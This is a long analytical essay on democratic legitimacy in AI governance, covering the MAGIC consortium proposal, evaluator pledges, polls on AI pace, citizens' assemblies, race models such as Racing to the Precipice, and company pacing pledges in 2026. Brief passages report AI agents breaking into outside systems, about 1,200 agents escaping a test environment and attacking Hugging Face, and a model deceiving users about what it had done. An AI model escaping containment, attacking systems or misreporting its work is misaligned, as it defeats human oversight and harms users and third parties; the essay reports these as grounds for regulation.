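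Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had asked a similar question in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning a safety summit. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes this approach as considering a technical system together with the social systems it belongs to. A technical study of software that screens job applicants might measure how often it makes mistakes, while a sociotechnical study would also cover who chose to buy the software and whether rejected applicants can appeal.

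Lazar and Nelson criticised a research agenda before most of the detailed plans for caps and joint projects appeared. Those plans meet part of their demand, because they change laws and institutions as well as models. But the question in their title still applies, since a plan can reorganise an industry without consulting the people it affects. After a workshop that Lazar co-organised, the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, and called the precise role these groups should play an open question.

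The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September 2026 that "the more technocratic wings of AI safety" had hesitated to work with Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and had wondered whether a mass movement would be destructive. This is one observer's impression, but it fits Katja Grace's account of a community that worried about antagonising AI researchers. The hesitation had faded by the time Sun spoke. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had appeared on Carlson's show, which suggests that he did not want experts to settle the matter among themselves.

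### Who would decide

The proposals themselves are better evidence of whether experts would replace democratic choice than the tone of a manifesto is. A reader can check each one for who chooses the people in charge, who can overrule them, and what the public would still decide.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the decision-makers | Who can overrule them | What the public decides directly |
|---|---|---|---|
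| MAGIC | Member governments | Member governments, acting together | Nothing |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Governments, beginning with the United States and China | The same governments | Nothing |
| Licensing under a national law | The government, as the law provides | The legislature and the courts | Who sits in the legislature |
| Evaluators under the AI companies' 2026 pledges | The companies | The companies | Nothing |
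| Frazier's council | Random selection | Later councils; companies can also decline to take part | Which three constitutions qualify |

MAGIC is the most revealing case because its supporters offered it as an answer to this objection. Miotti wrote that it would give the world "democratic oversight" of advanced AI. He quoted Ian Hogarth, who led the British taskforce and thought it deeply wrong that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-author Daniel Privitera, who held that unelected technology executives should not decide the direction or pace of AI development, including "whether, when, how and for what purpose" anyone builds transformative AI.

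Miotti's plan would take those decisions away from executives and give them to "world leaders and AI experts", who would decide when an innovation was safe and beneficial. The consortium would set the limit on training compute and the level of risk that companies may run, and would certify the regulators who judge them. It would also be the only organisation exempt from the most important rule. The signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss how the treaty was working and whether to change the limit. Miotti does not provide for a public vote at any stage.

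This would still be more democratic than the present arrangement in one respect, because voters could vote out a prime minister who mishandled AI but can't vote out Sam Altman. But Miotti wanted China among the members, and its leaders don't face competitive elections. A British or American voter could at most replace one government out of many, so "intergovernmental oversight" would be a more accurate name.

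The critics' case is clearest on acceptable risk. The American nuclear rule that Miotti took as his model limits added cancer risk to 0.1 per cent. Engineers can estimate how much a reactor raises the risk, but they can't use engineering to show that 0.1 per cent is the right limit. MAGIC would set the equivalent figure for human extinction. Suppose its scientists put the risk from a new system at one in a thousand and expected the system to cure most cancers. A patient with a year to live and the parent of a healthy baby might reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead, and expertise in machine learning would not qualify anyone to choose between them.

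Companies have already accepted the arrangement furthest from public control. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees as a possible conflict of interest. California has passed laws to set standards for evaluators and to register them. Its governor also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require companies to admit evaluators.

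The FRONTIER Act would write embedded evaluators into law. In November 2026 it was still unclear who would license and pay such auditors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper noting that industry proposals for audits mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Choosing which harms auditors look for is partly a decision about direction, and so far the companies have largely made it.

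AI companies have also consulted the public. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with broadening participation, but says that the companies set the agenda and that the results don't bind them. It also says these exercises filter out people without knowledge of AI, who make up most of the people AI will affect.

### The reply that elected bodies would decide

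Defenders can answer that treaties and statutes are democratic. A licensing law has to pass the legislature, and the United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The bill to ban superintelligence also came from elected politicians. Legislatures often set a goal and leave the details to specialists. Few people think it undemocratic that pharmacologists rather than voters decide whether a drug is safe, because elected politicians created the agency that employs them and can abolish it.

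This answer works well for national licensing but less well for plans that start elsewhere. Miotti suggested that the first national cap could come from an executive order, which can take effect without a vote in the legislature. An international body is also harder to correct than a national agency, because Congress can rewrite a licensing law on its own but needs the other parties' agreement to rewrite a treaty. The treaty is meant to make it hard for any one country to change its policy, which helps prevent a race but is bad for voters who come to think the treaty was a mistake.

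Defenders can also say that the race has no democratic mandate. No legislature voted to begin it, and a country that passes no law on AI leaves its pace and direction to the companies. This reply works well against anyone who treats regulation as the only intrusion on public choice, but most critics in this dispute don't hold that view. Gebru, Morozov and Eumans dislike private control at least as much as the defenders do, and object that what the proposals would put in its place would leave the public in much the same position.

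### What the polls show

The last reply is that the public wants restraint, so experts who design it are doing what people ask. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national US polls on this question from 2026, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
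| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
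| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

A majority in every poll favoured caution, but its size depended heavily on the question. CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, about a week apart, and support for stopping or slowing down was 55 per cent in the CBS poll and 77 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. News during that week may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac's cautious options said companies would wait until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, which gave respondents a reason for the delay and an end point. The CBS options gave neither,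 and only 41 per cent of Republicans chose them, compared with 68 per cent of Democrats.

In an earlier survey, in spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults about the trade-off more directly. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

These results refute the idea that AI safety researchers want to force restraint on a public that would rather race, but they don't show that the public consents to any particular plan. To consent to MAGIC, people would have to know what it was, be able to refuse it and be able to withdraw later. None of the five polls asked who should set a limit on AI, how long it should last or what people would give up for it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says polling can provide only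 "broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals.

All five questions were also about speed. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about extinction, her job or a data centre near her home, and would want a different response to each. The polls therefore support the defenders on pace but provide almost no evidence about the direction people want AI development to take.

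Miotti cited two surveys from 2023 in his case for MAGIC. In an American survey by the AI Policy Institute, 82 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. In a British survey commissioned by Control AI, where Miotti worked, 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. The British figures do not help MAGIC much. A watchdog sounds much more modest than a consortium with a monopoly on AGI, and the consortium could itself build superhuman systems once its researchers and world leaders were satisfied that doing so was safe.

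Polls also complicate the critics' position. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, but that they disagree about what the government should do first and whom to trust. In one survey it cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI safeguards. Critics who want policy to follow public opinion therefore have to accept that the public might choose to be governed by experts.

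### A citizens' assembly for AI

Critics who want more than polls and elections often propose citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people chosen at random hear evidence, argue and reach a decision. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, is the best-known advocate of applying the idea to AI. She argued for it in *Fortune* in 2023 and presented her most ambitious version in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

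Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting one another. For AI companies and governments, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang conclude that these companies and governments need assurance more than a world government to coerce them.

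For Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators with access to the laboratories could supply the verification. But a rival company, let alone a rival government, has little reason to trust evaluators whom the laboratories engage and who apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

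Landemore had already worked on how such a body might be built. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with a global assembly, according to Democracy Without Borders. Consulting people beyond the assembly would be harder, and she has suggested using AI companies' own models to put questions to their users. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes her observation that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, more people than any government or broadcaster has ever had in ongoing two-way contact. But the companies would then be running a consultation about themselves, and people who already use chatbots are not a random sample of humanity. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a global assembly that was already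 being set up, to deal first with climate change.

Landemore and Tang want the people to set the pace, as the title of their essay indicates. A trusted witness to a slowdown would fill a gap in the treaty proposals, but it would not have to discuss what AI is for. Their plan has more in common with the safety proposals than critics of technocracy might expect. It changes who oversees the slowdown, but the new overseers would still depend on evaluators to tell them what was happening inside the laboratories.

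An assembly independent of governments also has no power to enforce its decisions. The usual precedent for lay decisions about dangerous science had a government behind it. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, was divided over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards, and the city council wrote safeguards into law the following year.

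The residents' safeguards were very similar to those scientists had recommended at a conference the year before. That suggests ordinary people can handle technical evidence sensibly. It also means Cambridge might have ended up with much the same rules if it had asked the scientists. The residents' contribution was to make the rules acceptable to a frightened city, and it is unclear whether a few hundred strangers could do that for the whole world.

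The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests more modest tasks. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. MAGIC's kill switch would be an obvious place to start. Citizens could decide beforehand what would justify switching off a service that millions of people use, and review each decision to do so.

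Even an assembly would rely on experts. In Frazier's plan, specialists would compile the council's training material, and a government centre would vet it and test how models behaved under each constitution. The council could select constitutions but not draft them, although members of the public could submit one if they collected 100,000 signatures. Every arrangement gives experts a role, and the dispute is about whether they should advise the decision-makers or make the decisions themselves.

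### Whether participation is the right standard

Some people who care about democracy think the critics are asking for the wrong thing. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is a bad way to make AI democratic. He has five objections:

- The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't respond to a real need to make power legitimate.
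- It duplicates forms of government that already exist.
- It takes a lot of resources, which creates injustices of its own.
- The public has moral blind spots, so its decisions would create new problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

Himmelreich would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that already carry out collective decisions.

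Himmelreich's first objection has less force here than it might against a demand to vote on the design of a spam filter. A compute cap is a law that governments would enforce with inspections and penalties, and people are entitled to ask who authorised it. His objection about duplication is harder to answer. If a legislature has debated a licensing law, a regulator has to give reasons, and a court can strike down the regulator's decisions, it isn't obvious what an assembly would add. National licensing could do quite well by his standard, but MAGIC would do badly because no single legislature could hold it to account.

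The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions Landemore's approach on different grounds, arguing that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation and should instead study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike an assembly, which disbands when its work is done, a trade union or political party still exists the next year, when a company breaks its promise or a regulator loses interest. On this view, the movement that grew up around data centres and AI safety in 2026 may have done more for democratic control than an assembly would.

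More democracy might not lead to more caution either. If a well-informed assembly voted to build superintelligence next year, most safety researchers would still oppose it, because they care about whether everyone survives as well as who decides. Critics who reject AGI would be just as unhappy with the vote. Their objection to technocracy is real if they would accept the decision anyway, but if they would accept only a vote against AGI, they are mostly objecting to AGI.

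The defenders could answer much of the objection without giving up their proposals. Experts could estimate the risk from a new system, and a legislature or an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* already makes public support a condition for lifting the ban it proposes. Such changes would give people a voice in how fast AI advances and whether to build the most dangerous kinds. Deciding what to use AI for and who should own it would require separate laws, which a treaty limiting computing power would not prevent.

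## Whether race models treat competition as fixed

Discussions of an AI race often rely on a mathematical model in which a few developers each decide how careful to be. Critics can object that such models assume the race is already under way. Defenders can reply that people build them to find out what would make the race less dangerous, which would be pointless if the danger could not be reduced.

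Any model takes something as given. An economist who works out how a petrol tax affects driving may hold the number of cars constant without believing that nobody can buy or scrap one. Her assumptions alone are therefore weak evidence of what she thinks is natural. The quantities she varies and the outcomes she leaves out are better evidence.

### A race that somebody always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report two years before OpenAI was founded, so it described a race that might happen.

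In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

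A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it is or how capable the other teams are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

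Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Since its capability could be anywhere in a range of length μ, the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.

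The cut also has a cost. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It loses ε/n on average. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its own choice, when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose total safety. This agrees with the solution in the paper. With μ = 1 it gives the following results:

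| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this version, the gain from cutting corners, εse/μ, does not depend on the number of teams, n. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because they leave teams with less to lose by cutting corners. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose than a team with an even chance, because its own AI is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster.

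The 0 per cent in the table depends heavily on neither team knowing its own capability or its rival's. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams, the same two teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 56 per cent risk of disaster if each knows its own capability, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Today's developers publish test results for their models and know a good deal about one another, so the simplest version of the model probably understates the risk.

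### What the teams can and cannot change

Armstrong and colleagues treat two of the numbers in the formula as things people can change. They recommend reducing n by encouraging teams to merge, although their formulas include unusual cases in which more teams are safer. To reduce e, they suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects, an idea that MAGIC turned into a detailed plan ten years later. They also mention agreements that would let teams be more careful than they would be at equilibrium.

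This paper therefore does not treat competition as permanent, and it comes from the centre of the field, nine years before Katja Grace's essay. But it is eight pages long and gives these remedies only a few sentences, without working out how to change competition.

A law could also reduce enmity (e). Suppose two companies are racing, each cares only about its own profits, and the winner keeps everything. Then e is 1 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a law made the winner give a third of the profits to the loser, losing would be worth half as much as winning, so e would fall to 0.5. In the simplest version of the model, both companies would then choose total safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. The advantage of winning over losing therefore depends partly on rules about who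 gets the money, even though success is always worth 1 to the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues are more fatalistic about μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team very little. They write that "there is little we can do" about μ because it is "largely determined by the technology". Critics have this sort of remark in mind, but in the next sentence Armstrong and colleagues qualify it by suggesting that funders direct research towards approaches in which risk-taking has little reward. That would be a decision about what kind of AI to build, and they present it as a way to make the race safer.

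No team in the model can prevent AI from being built, because one score is always the highest and so there is always a winner. If every team is perfectly careful, the result is a successful AI, the best possible outcome in the model. The values of 1 and 0 are harmless, since they only fix the units. But the model has no third outcome, in which nobody builds the AI, for a team to value.

Adding a third outcome, in which nobody builds the AI, could change what a team prefers. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team wins half the time and then succeeds half the time, so the race is worth 0.25 to each of them. With five teams it is worth 0.04. A team that valued life without AI at 0.3 would rather nobody built the AI than take part in either race, but Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include that option. The destination reading fits their model very well.

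The origin reading fits the model in a weaker sense, because the model starts with n teams and includes no investors or founders who might explain why there are n of them. In 2013 there was hardly a race whose origins anyone could study, so this omission is poor evidence of what the authors believed. People who apply the model to today's industry have less excuse for leaving out investors such as Microsoft, which has put in billions of dollars.

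### Racing for something not worth winning

A more recent model gives market structure a much larger role. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might bring about doom.

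If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Since the total stays the same, the added danger comes from the division of the industry rather than from additional resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

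An example with invented numbers makes this less strange. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and nothing to the other firms. If any firm causes doom, every firm loses 200.

| Chance of doom | This firm builds AGI first | A rival builds AGI first | Nobody builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| 40% | −20 | −80 | 0 |

At a 40 per cent chance of doom, winning the race has an expected loss of 20. The firm races anyway because losing is much worse, with the same risk and no chance of the prize. In this example, AGI stops being worth building once the chance of doom passes one in three. The critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk above that level.

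The two rows also describe different kinds of race. At a 20 per cent risk, a firm would build AGI even if its rivals gave up, since 40 is better than 0. At 40 per cent, it would stop if it could be sure that everyone else would. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, makes the same distinction and calls the high-risk case a problem of coordination, not competition. That case is similar to the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common argument that "they" will build AGI if "we" don't, and lets readers enter their own estimates of doom with sliders. On the invented numbers used here, raising that estimate from 20 to 40 per cent would change the kind of race.

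The result helps explain why the heads of AI companies both warn about AGI and spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Sam Altman's support for licensing could therefore be self-interested even if he didn't want to keep newcomers out.

### The policies in the Chicago model

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine several policies that can each help in some circumstances. Mergers help by reducing the number of firms. A firm can also help by credibly committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

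A public AGI project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious. Unlike MAGIC, it would compete with them. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any additional team makes the race more dangerous, but all the teams in that model want the same thing. The Chicago result suggests that the effect of an extra competitor depends on who it is and what its owners want from it.

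Limits on resources are less straightforward. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical market size. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because a firm can take more precautions as well as move faster. Limiting resources in a small industry might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. This is a reason for caution in designing a compute cap, though a cap differs in that a company barred from spending money on a larger training run can still spend it on safety.

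Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Critics of Silicon Valley would probably hate this, since it means fewer AI companies with more resources each. But it would still reorganise the industry, and it follows from a model in which the industry's organisation largely determines the danger. Like the earlier model, this one does not treat competition as permanent.

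Race models only partly explain where competition comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute reckless behaviour to the number of firms and their resources, which is the kind of cause that critics say people overlook. But they assume, without explaining why, that being first is enormously valuable. That value depends on arrangements such as patents, antitrust law and who pays for the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats some of these as policy choices. It also finds that firms will race at an expected loss under a range of conditions it calls the "suicide region", and concludes that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to be first. Well-designed liability would deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, but it would have to cost companies something in advance, because nobody could sue them after an extinction.

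The destination reading also fits less well here. Calling the expected value of AGI negative means comparing it with a world without AGI, and *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't make that comparison. Above the critical market size, all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on policies that change how quickly and safely AGI arrives, but their result is a good argument for a ban.

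### Firms that can slow down or stop

In both of these models, the competitors choose how to run the race before anything is built. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead imagine two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

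Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5 per cent a year if they raced and by 2.5 per cent if they kept pace with safety. Keeping pace is better for both once the disaster risk from racing outweighs the extra 2.5 percentage points of annual growth.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit, no government intervenes, and each firm has to consider whether the other will race or pace. When the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. At an intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the same two firms might do either, depending on what they expect of each other. When the risk is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but permanent racing does not. Someone who thinks competition forces companies to race must therefore also make a claim about how large the risk is and how much of it the companies would bear.

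*Racing to Ruin* goes beyond pacing by letting a firm stop development for good and keep earning money from the technology it already has. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues only while further development raises its profits faster than it raises the risk of losing them. For example, it continues if another month of work would add 2 per cent to all its future profits at a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but stops if the risk is 3 per cent. If each firm can see at once whether the other has stopped, and the risk of further development eventually outweighs the added profit, neither continues past that point.

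In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race can end before anyone reaches AGI, but where it stops depends entirely on the firms' profits and their own losses in a disaster. The model leaves out any public that might want the firms to stop earlier or build something else. Like the other models, it starts with the competitors already in place, without an account of who funded them.

### When competition forces change

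None of these models explains why groups with other interests would join such a race. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Its opponents, often called constructivists, emphasise how people's choices and interests shape technology.

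Dafoe argues that both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale. A historian who studies how one company designed one product will find people arguing and choosing. One who compares whole societies over centuries may find that they ended up with similar weapons and factories whatever their people preferred. Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern through "military–economic adaptationism", in which military and economic competition limits the paths a society can take.

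Dafoe restated the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Japan, for example, limited its technology for more than two centuries, until American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years it had a new government and was rushing to catch up.

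Dafoe's account is close to one of the views that Cremer and Kemp criticised. Of these works, it gives the strongest support to the reading that the field treats competition as permanent, because the pressure it describes does not depend on what any one society wants. However, that pressure arises only if some group adopts the technology first, gains from it, and is free to use the gain against the rest. Japan's restraint lasted until a stronger outsider challenged it, and a treaty that included every possible challenger would leave no such outsider.

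AGI also differs from a steamship in that its effects are unproven. The American navy already knew that its ships worked, and Japan could see what they did, but nobody has built an AGI that would show whether it strengthens its owners or, as many safety writers fear, kills them along with everyone else. Competition usually weeds out technologies that ruin the people who adopt them, but this requires survivors who can learn from the mistake. Companies are pursuing AGI today because they believe it would give them an advantage, and argument can change that belief more easily than it can change the military advantage of an existing fleet.

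The works therefore bear differently on the three readings:

| Work | Origin reading | Permanence reading | Destination reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Weak support | Refuted | Strong support |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Some support, because the prize is assumed | Refuted | Some support from the policies, but not from the payoffs |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Weak support | Refuted | Refuted by *Racing to Ruin* |
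| Dafoe | Some support, because rivalry explains change and goes unexplained | Partial support, at the scale of whole societies | Little either way |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote as AI safety researchers, and their model leaves out a world without AI. The models that allow for such a world came thirteen years later, from economists and political scientists at universities. A defender of the field can cite these later models to show that thinking about a race does not require taking AGI as given, but they are weaker evidence that AI safety researchers had thought of it that way.

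## Whether companies can stop competing by agreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop racing once each sees that the other has stopped. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, and within a week some of their customers sued them for it. What companies do is a harder test of the defenders' case than a draft treaty, because a company that slows down gives up money. It is also a less direct test, because although Anthropic and OpenAI employ many AI safety researchers, their executives also answer to investors, so a broken promise may not reflect what the researchers believe.

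### Promises before the autumn of 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

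In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the clause would remove a team from the race just before the finish. People who thought competition was permanent would probably not have written it. But it also fits the destination reading well, since OpenAI would leave the race to help someone else finish it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, and companies seldom conclude that their rivals do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a company devoted to safety, and the two have competed ever since.

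Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a long lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes, so the remaining commitment applied mainly when pausing would do Anthropic little competitive harm. By June Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

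Critics can fairly cite the dropped pledge as evidence that a safety-minded company came to treat competition as inescapable. But a promise to slow down if others do makes sense only if the others might slow down. In the invented example of a race with a 40 per cent chance of doom, a firm would make this promise if it were willing to stop once it was sure its rivals would. It would also make the promise if it never expected to have to keep it, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which is true.

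OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a much plainer statement about inevitability in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They mentioned the enormous benefits, the falling cost and the growing number of developers, all of which depend partly on law and investment. They also called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and because that phrase gives no cause, it is a very strong example for Barkett.

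### The pacing proposals

*Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 admitting "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei cited the attack and signs that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors.

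Companies could carry out the essay's proposal for embedded evaluators one at a time, but its plan for shared standards requires rivals to cooperate. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering taking part, describes how that cooperation might work. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to certify the model's alignment before going further. Companies might also limit the kinds of training run they carried out, the use of AI to improve AI, and the compute they used, which would amount to a compute cap that they set themselves.

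Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes a longer statement in which Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, but not stopping. He said the company had begun to write safety cases before the training runs likely to add most to a model's abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the plan in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, partly because the model deceived users about what it had done. Altman described the cancellation as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Any company might withhold a bad product for that reason, with or without a pact.

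On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and proposed five principles for a federal law, which Common Dreams and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
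- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, such as the possible wait of 60 to 90 days, would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people in the loop.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

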